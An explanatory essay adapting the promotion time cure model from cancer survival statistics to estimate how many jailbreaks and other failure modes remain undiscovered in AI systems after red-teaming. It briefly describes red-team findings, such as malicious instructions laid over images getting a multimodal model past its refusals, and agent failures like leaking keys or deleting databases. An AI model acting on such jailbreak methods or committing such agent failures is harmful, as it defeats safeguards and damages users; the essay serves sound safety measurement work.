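# Estimating undiscovered failure modes in a deployed AI system from the timing of first discoveries: the promotion time model and its assumptions under red-teaming

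## What does it mean to count failures that nobody has found yet?

A failure mode is a distinct way to make an AI system behave unacceptably. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, such as leaking secret access keys, deleting an important database or installing a malicious package. An agent that deletes databases fifty times through the same misunderstanding has one failure mode and fifty instances of it. The boundary between one failure mode and the next is partly a matter of choice. One practical rule from Li and colleagues is to count a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have dealt with it.

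A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block, such as instructions for building weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*, glossary). Jailbreaks raise the same counting problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a single attack instance, such as one harmful request rewritten in the Base64 text encoding, from the method that generates such rewritings. One method can produce any number of instances, so a useful count must be of methods, or of the weaknesses behind them.

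Red-teaming is the deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one operation that tested a model that reads both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers laid malicious instructions over a picture. One of the paper's eight lessons is that nobody ever finishes securing an AI system. If so, a developer cannot wait for a complete list of failures, and has to judge how incomplete the current list is.

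Suppose a developer has found ten failure modes. The developer can't tell from the list whether one more remains or several hundred, but the best next step depends on that number. If only one remains, another week of testing may well find it. If hundreds remain, fixing them one at a time is impractical, and the developer should probably spend the money on defences that don't require knowing each failure, such as monitoring the system's use or limiting who has access to it.

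Published counts rarely show how many failures remain undiscovered. In June 2026 the AI security company 0DIN tried known jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the testers lost access to the model early. The fall from 130 to 11 is decent evidence that Anthropic fixed many known vulnerabilities, but much weaker evidence about undiscovered ones, since a developer can train and filter against known techniques without blocking unknown ones.

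The promotion time model is a way to infer a hidden number from the times at which things come to light. Yakovlev and Tsodikov proposed it in 1996, with cancer relapse as the event. De Oliveira and Almeida (2026), in *A modified score function for monotone likelihood*, note that the mathematics is not specific to biology. *The Deep Promotion Time Cure Model* (2023), for instance, applies it to US mortgages, with default in place of relapse. No published work appears to apply it to jailbreaks, so anyone who wants to use it on AI failures has to construct the application from the statistical literatures on medical survival and software reliability.

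### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks how much remains undiscovered may want the number of failure modes that nobody has found. They may instead want the probability that the next user runs into one of these, which is closely related to what statisticians call the missing mass (the probability that the next failure observed is of a kind not yet seen). Or they may want to know how much more effort testers will need before they find another. The number and the probability can easily point in opposite directions:

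- Ten unknown failure modes, each affecting 1 user in 100,000: at most 1 user in 10,000 meets any of them.
- One unknown failure mode, affecting 1 user in 100: 1 user in 100 meets it.

One system can have ten times as many failure modes as another and pose a hundredth of the risk to an ordinary user. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) gives an example from conventional software, in which ten defects behind an obscure configuration menu threaten fewer people than one defect on the sign-in screen. The paper concludes that the number of remaining defects, which most of the software reliability literature estimates, is the wrong quantity for deciding whether to release software.

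For jailbreaks that conclusion seems too strong, because it treats the next user as a random draw from the population of users. Attackers search for rare failures deliberately. Once one of them posts a working jailbreak on a forum, anyone who reads the post can use a prompt that only one user in 100,000 would have found by chance. The number of failure modes therefore matters more under attack than under ordinary use.

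If testers acted exactly like random users, with one session each, they would need about 10,000 sessions on average to find a new failure mode in the first system and about 100 in the second, even though the first has more failure modes. Skilled testers who head straight for obscure features might reverse the order. So a long period without discoveries is not in itself a sign that few failures remain, and its length depends on who is testing as well as on the system.

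None of the three quantities reflects how severe a failure is, and a plain count gives a critical jailbreak the same weight as a trivial one. In a draft severity scale published in 2026, Anthropic grades cybersecurity jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of them. The usual remedy is to narrow the definition of a failure before counting, so that the count includes only failures above some level of severity.

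### Effort as the clock

Effort time measures when a failure was found by how much testing had been done, in hours, queries or dollars. Calendar time is a poor measure because the amount of testing varies from month to month. If nobody attacks a model in August, nobody will discover failures that month, and a crowd of hobbyists who arrive in September may find more in a weekend than a small team found all year.

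The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, already reports the effort needed to find a jailbreak. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as much effort on one as on the other to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. A universal jailbreak is a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, describes a rise in the time needed from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models, a difference that would be lost if discoveries were recorded only by date.

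Hours are harder to measure when the testers are volunteers working at home. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of a defence against jailbreaks, estimates them by dividing time into equal intervals, treating a tester as active in any interval that contains at least one query, and adding up the active intervals. The researchers chose the interval length that gave totals closest to the hours testers reported in a survey, and they warn that people may overstate such hours. Queries are easier to count, but automatically generating a thousand variants of a prompt takes far less than a thousand times the effort of writing it.

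### Survival, hazard and censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, which in medicine is often death or relapse. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, show the usual first step with cancer patients by converting each patient's dates to time since diagnosis, so that everyone begins at zero. In red-teaming, an AI system takes the patient's place, time starts at the first hour of testing, and the event is the discovery of any failure mode.

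Suppose a red team tests eight AI systems, spending up to 100 hours on each and stopping as soon as it finds a failure mode. It finds a failure mode in five of the systems, after 4, 9, 15, 30 and 70 hours. It finds none in the other three after the full 100 hours.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a system gets past time t without the event. Five of the eight systems were still unbroken at 20 hours, so the estimate of S(20) is 5/8, or about 0.63. At 100 hours it is 3/8.

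The hazard is the rate at which the event happens among systems that have not yet had it. In the first 20 hours of the example, the team made three finds in 128 hours of testing across all the systems, or 2.3 per 100 hours. Between 20 and 100 hours, it made two finds in 300 hours of testing, or about 0.7 per 100 hours. The hazard may have fallen because the fragile systems dropped out early and left the tougher ones, even if no system became harder to break.

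The remaining three systems are censored, which means that observation stopped before the team found a failure, so the team knows only that the time to failure is longer than 100 hours. Leaving them out seriously underestimates the average time, because the five systems that the team did break average only 26 hours. Entering the other three as if they had failed at exactly 100 hours raises the average to 54, which is still too low. The team cannot tell from the data whether any one of the three would have broken in the 101st hour or has no failure mode for any team to find.

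Claude Fable 5 provides a real case. According to SC Media (2026), a public programme that paid outsiders for finds logged about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours before the model's release. It produced no universal jailbreak and two narrower ones, which worked only on simpler tasks. If the event is a universal jailbreak, the observation is censored at 1,000 hours, but if it is a jailbreak of any kind, the event happened twice. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test of the same model. Hours of effort are evidently comparable only among testers of similar skill.

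*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the closest published work to a promotion time analysis. The researchers set an automated attacker on AI agents with up to ten strategies for each harmful task, and stopped at the first success. They measure time by the number of strategies tried. The survival function at s is the probability that no jailbreak has occurred by strategy s, and the hazard is the probability that strategy s works after all the earlier ones have failed. They use these functions to compare how quickly agents are jailbroken, for example when attacked in different languages, but do not try to infer how many ways of breaking an agent exist.

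### The Poisson and Weibull distributions

To estimate the number of undiscovered failure modes from the times of first discoveries, the promotion time model needs one distribution for how many failure modes a system has and another for how long each stays hidden.

For the number, which is written N, it uses the Poisson distribution. This is the standard description of a count of rare, independent occurrences: there are a great many places where a failure could hide, and each has a small chance of containing one. It has a single parameter, the mean θ, and the probability of exactly n failure modes is

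P(N = n) = θⁿ exp(−θ) / n!

With θ = 2, a system has no failure modes with probability 0.14, one with probability 0.27, two with probability 0.27, three with probability 0.18, and four or more with probability 0.14. Each deployed system has a definite number of failure modes, and the distribution describes how that number varies among similar systems, or how unsure an observer should be about one of them. The Poisson distribution assumes that failure modes arise independently, which is doubtful because a single gap in a model's safety training could create a dozen at once. The number of failure modes would then vary more from system to system than a Poisson distribution allows.

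For the times, a common choice is the Weibull distribution. The probability that testers have found a given failure mode by effort time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ, measured in the same units as t, determines how quickly testers find the failure mode. The probability that they have found it by t = λ is 63%, whatever k is. The shape k determines how the hazard changes over time. With λ at 100 hours, the probabilities of discovery are as follows.

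| Shape | By 10 hours | By 100 hours | By 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 27% | 63% | 86% |
| k = 1 | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| k = 2 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer a failure mode has stayed hidden, the less likely the next hour is to expose it. Clark and colleagues give patients recovering from surgery as the medical example, and testers who try their best ideas first would produce the same pattern. When k is 1, the hazard is constant, so a failure mode that is still hidden has the same chance of being found in the next hour however long testing has run. This would suit a program that sends random prompts and doesn't use the replies to choose later ones. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it might when a team spends its first days learning how an unfamiliar system works.

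The choice of k matters most late in testing, when a developer is deciding whether to stop. If the scale is 100 hours, a failure mode with k = 0.5 still has a 14% chance of being undiscovered after 400 hours, compared with 2% for k = 1. Two developers who agree on the scale but not on k could therefore differ sevenfold about how much remains.

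## How does the promotion time model turn a first event into a number of hidden causes?

After treatment for cancer, a patient may still carry a few tumour cells that can grow back. Nobody can count these cells, and a doctor sees only whether and when a tumour reappears. That date depends on the first cell to produce a detectable tumour. Yakovlev and colleagues built a model of this situation in the 1990s, in which the promotion time is the time one surviving cell takes to produce a detectable tumour. *A General Class of Bayesian Survival Models with Zero and Nonzero Cure Fractions* (Yin and Ibrahim, 2005) traces the model to work from 1993, three years before the book by Yakovlev and Tsodikov.

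In red-teaming, the surviving cells correspond to the failure modes that remain in the system after safety training, and each cell's promotion time corresponds to the effort time at which testers find that failure mode.

*A new Bayesian model for survival data with a surviving fraction* (Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha, 1999) gave the model its Bayesian form. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is known about a quantity before the data arrive, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The paper applies the model to a trial of treatments for melanoma, a skin cancer. *Bayesian Analysis and Applications of a Model for Survival Data* (Tong, 2002) reanalyzes the same data (174 deaths and 110 censored patients) and notes that the survival curve levels off at later times, as it would if some patients were permanently free of the disease.

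### The mixture cure model

Statisticians already had a simpler model for curves that level off. Sanyal (2026), in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, cites versions by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. In this mixture cure model, each patient is either cured, with probability π, or susceptible:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) Sᵤ(t)

Here Sᵤ(t) is the survival function of the susceptible patients alone. A red team could use the model to estimate what share of AI systems have no failure modes and how quickly the rest fail. It could not estimate how many failure modes a system has, because the model does not include that number.

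The promotion time model replaces the yes-or-no cure status with a count of hidden causes, so the chance of being cured and the speed of relapse both depend on that count. Linero, Rubio and Basak (2026), in *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models*, regard this link as an advantage because data on either help estimate the other. In red-teaming, a system with a higher expected number of failure modes is less likely to have none and will probably fail sooner.

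### Deriving the survival function

Take a system with exactly n failure modes. If testers have found nothing by time t, all n discovery times must be later than t. Each is later with probability 1 − F(t), and if the times are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(T > t given N = n) = (1 − F(t))ⁿ

The time of the first discovery, T, is the earliest of the n times. When n is 0, the right-hand side equals 1 because testers cannot break a system that has no failure modes.

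Since nobody knows n, the next step is to average over its possible values, weighting each by its Poisson probability:

S(t) = Σ (1 − F(t))ⁿ × θⁿ exp(−θ) / n!

The sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Taking exp(−θ) outside leaves the sum of [θ(1 − F(t))]ⁿ / n!, which is the standard series for exp(θ(1 − F(t))). Therefore

S(t) = exp(−θ) × exp(θ(1 − F(t))) = exp(−θF(t))

Suppose systems of some type have three failure modes on average (θ = 3) and the discovery times follow a Weibull distribution with λ = 100 hours and k = 1. By 50 hours, testers have found any given failure mode with probability F(50) = 1 − exp(−0.5) = 0.393. They have found no failure modes in about three in ten such systems, since the probability of this is exp(−3 × 0.393) = 0.307.

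The time of the first discovery is evidence about the number of failure modes because the more there are, the earlier the first one tends to be found. With this F, half of all systems break within 118 hours if θ is 1, within 26 hours if θ is 3, and within 7 hours if θ is 10. A break in the seventh hour is therefore some reason to suspect a large θ, although a single quick find could easily be luck. The inference also depends on knowing F, since a few easy failure modes could produce the same early find as many hard ones.

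Zhao and Kızılaslan (2024), in *A note on promotion time cure models with a new biological consideration*, compare the model to a series system in engineering, which fails as soon as any one of its parts fails. In the model, however, the number of parts is random and may be zero.

### The hazard and the plateau

The hazard is the rate at which the logarithm of S(t) falls. Since log S(t) = −θF(t), the hazard is θf(t), where f(t) is the density of the discovery times, or the rate at which F(t) rises. For Weibull times,

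h(t) = θ (k/λ) (t/λ)^(k−1) exp(−(t/λ)^k)

In the example, the hazard starts at 3 per 100 hours of testing and drops to 1.8 at 50 hours and 0.4 at 200 hours. It falls even though each failure mode has a constant hazard (k = 1), because the more fragile systems fail early and drop out, as in the eight-system example. If k were 2, the hazard would rise until about 71 hours and then fall.

As t increases, F(t) approaches 1 and S(t) approaches exp(−θ), the zero-failure probability. With θ = 3 this limit is about 0.05, so about one system in twenty would survive any amount of testing.

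| Effort time | Chance of no discovery | Expected number still hidden | Chance that none exists, given no discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1.000 | 3.00 | 0.050 |
| 50 hours | 0.307 | 1.82 | 0.162 |
| 100 hours | 0.150 | 1.10 | 0.332 |
| 200 hours | 0.075 | 0.41 | 0.666 |
| 400 hours | 0.053 | 0.05 | 0.946 |

The two right-hand columns come from the formula for the remaining count, derived below. Anyone who already knew θ and F would need about 400 hours without a discovery to be 95% sure that a system of this type had no failure modes.

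### Covariates

Covariates are measured characteristics that may affect the outcome, such as a patient's age or the kind of safety training a model received. They usually enter through θ:

θ = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The exponential keeps θ positive. Let x₁ be 1 for models that had an extra round of safety training and 0 for the others, and suppose β₁ = −0.69. The extra training then halves θ, from 3 to 1.5, and raises the zero-failure probability from 5% to 22%. It also halves the hazard at every moment, since the hazard is θf(t) and f(t) has not changed. This property is called proportional hazards. The mixture cure model lacks it, which Yin and Ibrahim count as a weakness. An analyst with no prior opinion about the coefficients may also want to treat every value as equally plausible. Yin and Ibrahim cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that the promotion time model still gives a valid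 posterior distribution in this case, under mild conditions, whereas the mixture model never does.

Some characteristics belong in F instead. A more skilled tester finds failure modes sooner but does not change how many the system has. It may be unclear where a change to the system itself belongs. The AI Security Institute's 40-fold difference in effort between two models could mean that the model that took more effort had fewer weaknesses, or that it had just as many but they were better hidden.

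Medical researchers face the same ambiguity when a treatment might either cure more patients or only delay relapse. Linero and colleagues analysed 3,864 breast cancer patients who received either paclitaxel or an established drug combination. Over 115 months, patients on paclitaxel averaged about 2.2 fewer disease-free months. They attributed most of the gap to fewer cures and found little sign that the uncured patients relapsed any sooner. Red-teaming does not yet have a study comparable to this randomised trial, which followed patients for nearly ten years.

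### The same curve can imply different numbers

The promotion time model can also be written as a mixture. As Tong shows, its survival function equals

exp(−θ) + (1 − exp(−θ)) S*(t)

where S*(t) is the survival function among systems with at least one failure mode. This is a mixture cure model with π = exp(−θ). The conversion works in the other direction too, so any mixture curve with a plateau above zero is also a promotion time curve for some θ and F.

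Suppose that a survival curve levels off at 5%. In the promotion time model, the average number of failure modes per system, θ, is then −log(0.05), or about 3. The mixture model can be interpreted as assuming that each system has either no failure mode or one, which gives an average of 0.95 for the same curve. If a system can have up to two, each present independently with the same probability, the average is 1.55. All three models can produce exactly the same distribution of first discovery times, even though the highest average is about three times the lowest.

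Yin and Ibrahim (2005), in *Cure rate models*, built a family of models with the mixture model at one end and the promotion time model at the other, and fitted it to data from 427 melanoma patients. They remark that most real data sets contain little information that would strongly favour one member of the family. The estimated number of hidden causes therefore comes largely from the Poisson assumption. For cancer there is a biological argument for that assumption, since treatment kills most of a very large number of cells and leaves a few survivors at random. The corresponding argument for AI systems is plausible but much less well tested.

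### How many remain

The model also gives a distribution for the number of failure modes that are still hidden at time t. Start with a system in which testers have found nothing. The probability that it has n failure modes and that all of them are still hidden is

[θ(1 − F(t))]ⁿ exp(−θ) / n!

Dividing by S(t), the probability of no discovery by time t, gives a Poisson distribution for the number of failure modes, with mean θ(1 − F(t)). In the example, the mean after 50 hours without a discovery is 3 × 0.607 = 1.82. The probability that the system has no failure modes is then exp(−1.82) = 0.162, up from 0.050 before testing.

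Now suppose that the first discovery comes at exactly time t. Any of the n failure modes could be the one found, and the other n − 1 must have later times, so the probability density is n f(t) (1 − F(t))ⁿ⁻¹. After multiplying by the Poisson probability of n and writing m for the n − 1 that remain, the part that depends on m is

[θ(1 − F(t))]ᵐ / m!

This is the same Poisson distribution. Linero and colleagues use this result to fit their model. In each iteration, their algorithm draws the number of unobserved events for each patient, whether relapsed or censored, from a Poisson distribution with mean θ(1 − F).

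When θ and F are known, a discovery gives no information about how many failure modes are still hidden. If one team tests a system for 50 hours and finds nothing, while another tests a similar system and makes its first discovery in the fiftieth hour, both systems have 1.82 failure modes still hidden on average. This is surprising at first, since most people would worry more about the second system, or perhaps less because it now has one fewer hidden failure.

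The discovery raises the expected original number of failure modes from 1.82 to 2.82, because systems with many failure modes are more likely to produce a discovery at that moment. One of those failure modes is no longer hidden, so the expected number still hidden stays at 1.82. The two effects cancel exactly only if the number of failure modes follows a Poisson distribution. If every system had exactly three failure modes, two would remain hidden after the discovery, compared with three if there had been no discovery. If the number varied more between systems than a Poisson distribution allows, as in the negative binomial distribution, a discovery would increase the expected number still hidden.

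### When θ is uncertain

In practice nobody knows θ. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express this uncertainty. It covers positive numbers and has two parameters, a shape a and a rate b, with mean a/b. With a = 1 and b = 1/3, the mean is again 3, but the distribution is wide, with a 10% chance that θ is below 0.3 and a 10% chance that it is above 6.9. We still assume F is known, with λ = 100 hours and k = 1.

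Testing without a discovery until time t has probability exp(−θF(t)), and multiplying the gamma prior by this gives another gamma distribution with F(t) added to the rate. A first discovery at time t has density θf(t) exp(−θF(t)). The extra factor θ adds 1 to the shape. At 50 hours the new rate is 0.333 + 0.393 = 0.727, and the calculation is short:

- With no discovery, the mean of θ is 1/0.727 = 1.38, and the expected remainder is 1.38 × 0.607 = 0.83.
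- With a first discovery at 50 hours, the mean of θ is 2/0.727 = 2.75, and the expected remainder is 2.75 × 0.607 = 1.67.

The discovery now doubles the expected remainder entirely by changing the estimate of θ. Its timing also matters a good deal.

| Effort time | Expected remainder, no discovery yet | Expected remainder, first discovery at this time | Expected remainder if θ is known to be 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
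| 5 hours | 2.49 | 4.98 | 2.85 |
| 50 hours | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| 200 hours | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

If the testers find their first failure mode in the fifth hour, the expected number still hidden rises from 3 to about 5, even though the one they found no longer counts. The expected number falls to 0.23 if the first find comes after 200 hours.

A discovery changes the estimate more when θ was more uncertain beforehand. In general, it multiplies the expected remainder by (a + 1)/a. With a much narrower prior that has the same mean (a = 10 and b = 10/3), the expected remainder at 50 hours is 1.63 without a discovery and 1.79 with one.

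The spread of the prior also affects how reassuring a clean test is. Averaging exp(−θF(t)) over a gamma distribution gives a survival function that Sanyal lists among the existing variants of the model, and with a = 1 and b = 1/3 it is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + 3F(t))

The chance of no discovery in 50 hours is then 0.459, and the chance that no failure mode exists, given no discovery, is 0.545. With θ fixed at 3, the second probability was only 0.162, although the test and the average number of failure modes were the same. Much of the difference was there before testing began, since the wide prior already gave a 25% chance of no failure modes. A developer who quotes such a probability should publish the prior with it.

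### The assumptions

The results above depend on five assumptions:

- The number of failure modes follows a Poisson distribution. This gives the survival function its simple form and makes the remainder the same with or without a discovery.
- The discovery times are independent of one another and of N. Finding one failure mode must not make the next easier or harder to find, and a system with many must not reveal each of them any faster.
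- All the failure modes have the same discovery-time distribution F.
- The pool is fixed. N takes its value before testing starts, and nobody adds or removes hidden failure modes while testing continues.
- Each failure mode counts once. Testers can recognise a second instance of something they have already found and do not record it as new.

The Poisson assumption can still hold after some kinds of intervention. Sanyal describes a version by Pal and Roy in which a patient starts with a Poisson number of risk factors and treatment leaves each one active with probability p. The number left is still Poisson, with its mean multiplied by p. Safety training that removed each failure mode independently with the same probability would also leave a Poisson number, but training that removed related failures in groups would not.

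Failure modes can differ in how hard they are to discover, even though the model uses a common F. Zhao and Kızılaslan divide the tumour cells into types, each with its own distribution, and find that the survival function is still exp(−θF(t)) if F is the average of those distributions, weighted by how common each type is. But the average of several Weibull distributions is generally not a Weibull distribution, and fitting a single Weibull distribution to it can be badly misleading.

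Suppose that θ is 3 and that half of all failure modes are easy, with λ = 20 hours, and half are hard, with λ = 2,000 hours. After 100 hours of testing, 21% of systems are still unbroken, and after 200 hours, 19% are. A team that saw the curve flatten like this might conclude that nearly 20% of systems have no failure modes. The true proportion is 5%, and the other survivors have hard failure modes that the testers have not reached. Sanyal likewise warns that a plateau in patients' observed survival curve cannot establish a cure without further assumptions and long enough follow-up.

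## What data would the model need, and could they separate few failures from many?

The promotion time model estimates θ, the average number of hidden causes, by comparing many subjects. In a cancer trial with 400 patients, each patient's number of hidden causes is a separate draw from the Poisson distribution.

A developer with one deployed system has only one draw of the number of failure modes and one time of first discovery. To estimate θ from data instead of assuming it in a prior, the developer needs repeated observations, like those that multiple patients provide in a clinical study. These could come from separate teams testing one system, separate kinds of harm within one system, or separate model releases.

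### Several teams testing one system

Teams are the easiest to collect. Anthropic's first bounty programme for *Constitutional Classifiers* had 183 active participants, and a public demonstration soon afterwards had 339. But everyone in such a programme attacks the same system, so they all share one N. If the system has N failure modes, the probability that a given team has found nothing by time t is

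S(t) = (1 − F(t))^N

There is no averaging over a Poisson distribution here, because N doesn't vary from team to team. With exponential discovery times (k = 1), 1 − F(t) is exp(−t/λ), and the formula becomes

S(t) = exp(−Nt/λ)

The distribution of each team's time to its first find depends only on the ratio N/λ. A system with 3 failure modes and a λ of 100 hours therefore produces the same distribution, with an average of 33 hours, as a system with 30 failure modes and a λ of 1,000 hours. Data from a thousand teams would give a very precise estimate of that average but could not show whether the system had 3 failure modes or 30.

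N still can't be estimated with a different Weibull shape k, because the survival function is exp(−N(t/λ)^k) and the data determine only k and the combination N/λ^k. Some other families of distributions would give an estimate of N, but only because the analyst had assumed their exact shape. A discovery-time distribution F(t) with 1 − F(t) = S(t)^(1/N) reproduces any survival curve S(t) that falls towards zero, for any N of at least one.

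Fitting the promotion time model to teams anyway could give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that half the teams attacking one system are experts, who need 10 hours on average to find a failure mode, and half are novices, who need 1,000. About 45% of the teams will have found nothing after 100 hours, and 41% after 200 hours. An analyst who treated the teams as patients would see a plateau and might conclude that the zero-failure probability is about 40%, with θ around 0.9, even though more than half the teams had already found a failure mode in the system.

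### Harm domains and model releases

A model could have separate sets of failure modes for biological misuse, cyberattacks and other kinds of harm. Davies describes a model on which the AI Security Institute needed about 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gap to the developer's targeted investment in biological safeguards. Domains therefore differ for known reasons, and a single model has too few domains to estimate both those differences and θ.

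Domains are also not independent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models using an attacker's costs in place of time. On Grok 4.5, $24 was enough to find a universal jailbreak in the cyber domain, and $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. A single failure mode of that kind would be counted once in each domain.

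Model releases are the closest match to patients, because each one brings new training and often new safeguards, but there are few of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 advanced systems over two years, while Yin and Ibrahim fitted their family of models to data from 427 melanoma patients. Successive releases from one developer also share training data and safeguards, so they probably inherit some failure modes. Thirty releases from five developers may therefore provide much less information than thirty unrelated systems.

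The testers change between releases too. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods. Work that took a team seven hours in 2025 might have taken the same team twenty hours a year earlier. F therefore changes from one release to the next, and an analyst who ignored this would underestimate how much safeguards had improved.

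### The trade-off between θ and λ

Suppose that an analyst has a good supply of comparable releases, each with its own N. The promotion time model now applies properly, and its survival function is exp(−θF(t)). But when testing is short compared with λ, the Weibull distribution is close to a simple power:

F(t) ≈ (t/λ)^k

The survival function is then approximately exp(−(θ/λ^k) t^k). As with the teams, θ and λ appear only in the ratio θ/λ^k. Many failure modes that are hard to find therefore produce nearly the same data as a few that are easy to find.

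Suppose two types of system both have k = 1. One has three failure modes on average (θ = 3) with λ = 100 hours, and the other has thirty (θ = 30) with λ = 1,000 hours. After 20 hours of testing, the probability of no discovery is 0.58 for the type with few failure modes and 0.55 for the type with many. Yet on average about 2.5 failure modes are still hidden in the first type and 29 in the second.

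| Testing per system | No discovery if θ = 3, λ = 100 | No discovery if θ = 30, λ = 1,000 | Systems needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.58 | 0.55 | about 1,900 |
| 100 hours | 0.15 | 0.06 | about 70 |
| 400 hours | 0.05 | 0.00005 | about 30 |

The last column gives the number of systems needed for an 80% chance of recognising a θ of 3, with at most a 5% chance of reaching that conclusion when θ is really 30. It is calculated for an analyst who looks only at which systems are still unbroken. Using the exact times of discovery would reduce the 1,900 to roughly 1,500. All of these figures apply only if the analyst knows that one of the two descriptions is correct. If the rate of early finds were also unknown, 20 hours of testing would require roughly 5,000 systems, far more than the number of advanced models that exist.

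Longer testing solves the problem only when θ is small. The survival curve levels off at exp(−θ), so to expect one system to survive indefinitely, an analyst needs about 20 systems if θ is 3, about 22,000 if θ is 10, and about 10 trillion if θ is 30.

Testing each system for longer doesn't solve this, because testers stop timing at the first discovery, which comes early when there are many failure modes. In the type with θ = 30, the first discovery comes after about 33 hours on average, when any particular failure mode still has a 97% chance of being hidden. The data therefore end before F has curved enough for us to estimate λ.

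### Sufficient follow-up

Medical statisticians call follow-up, their equivalent of the testing period, "sufficient" if the longest possible observation is at least as long as the longest possible time to relapse among patients who are not cured. Otherwise, a patient who is still well at the end might be cured or might be about to relapse, and the data look the same in both cases.

Ibi and Omori (2026), in *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up*, measured the error in the estimated cure rate when follow-up stops early. They simulated 3,000-day trials in which 20% of patients were truly cured, and used the height of the survival curve at the end of the trial as the estimate.

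- When 22% of the uncured patients had yet to relapse at the end, the average estimate was 38%.
- When fewer than 2% had yet to relapse, it was 21.5%.
- When almost none had, it was 20%.

Two corrections for short follow-up reduced the 38% estimate only to 34% and 36%. In the promotion time model, a true zero-failure probability of 20% means that θ is 1.6, but an estimate of 38% would give a θ of just under 1, so short testing makes systems look safer than they are.

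Weibull discovery times can never strictly satisfy the condition, because the distribution has no maximum. An analyst has to accept a small probability that a given failure mode is still undiscovered when testing ends. With λ = 100 hours, testers need 461 hours to have a 99% probability of finding a given failure mode if k = 1, and 2,121 hours if k = 0.5.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives current guidance on checking whether follow-up is long enough. It starts with expert judgement about whether a cure is plausible, then a visual check that the survival curve has levelled off, and only then formal tests. Its main example is one arm of a leukaemia trial with 261 patients. The last recorded event (a relapse, death or failed treatment) came 4.6 years after the patient joined the trial, and the longest observation lasted 7.3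 years.

One test, qₙ, uses the quiet period between the last event and the end of observation, which was 2.7 years in the trial. The analyst counts the events in the same length of time before the last event. A long quiet period after many events suggests that events have stopped. The follow-up is considered sufficient if the count is 10 or more, and the trial had 19.

In the earlier example of eight AI systems, the red team made finds at 4, 9, 15, 30 and 70 hours and stopped at 100. The quiet period after the last find is 30 hours, and only the last find falls in the 30 hours ending at hour 70. The test fails, and it would have failed however long the team had continued, because it needs ten finds and there were only five.

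Selukar and Othus proposed another check, RECeUS. An analyst fits several models and accepts a cure model only if it fits better than models without a cured group, and if it estimates that more than 2.5% of patients are cured and that uncured patients make up less than 5% of those still event-free at the end of follow-up. The leukaemia trial passed easily, with an estimated 32% of patients cured and uncured patients making up 0.6% of those still event-free.

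The 2.5% threshold for the zero-failure probability corresponds to θ = 3.7, so RECeUS would reject the model for any type of system that averages more than 3.7 failure modes. For the type with θ = 3 and λ = 100 hours, meeting the 5% condition takes about 412 hours of testing per system.

*A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much longer a study should run by fitting a Weibull cure model and extending it to the time at which only a chosen small share of the uncured patients would remain. This is useful when the fit is already good. In short red-teaming studies it would be circular, because the answer is proportional to λ and short testing can't determine λ. An analyst who believed λ was 100 hours when it was really 1,000 would plan for 461 hours instead of 4,605.

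The accompanying test starts by assuming that follow-up is sufficient and rejects this only if the observed survival curve ends clearly above the fitted plateau. With a few dozen AI systems, it would rarely reject that assumption, so passing it would be weak evidence that follow-up is sufficient. The qₙ test starts by assuming that follow-up is insufficient, which is safer for a developer deciding whether to stop.

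### Plateaus without a cured group

Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, show that large samples and formal tests are not enough. They simulated 5,000 patients in two groups of 2,500 and stopped observing each one at a random time between 2 and 3 years (the time unit is arbitrary). Both survival curves levelled off. In both groups, the standard tests found a cured share greater than zero and sufficient follow-up, and the plateaus were estimated at 56% and 54% with a cure model.

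Nobody in the simulation was cured. The hazard rose and fell in a regular wave, and observation had stopped while it was low. When Putter and Andersen extended the same data to between 6 and 7 years, both plateaus fell to about 25%, and the data passed the tests again. As promotion time estimates, the two fits would give a θ of about 0.6 and then about 1.4, but no finite value is right because everyone eventually has the event.

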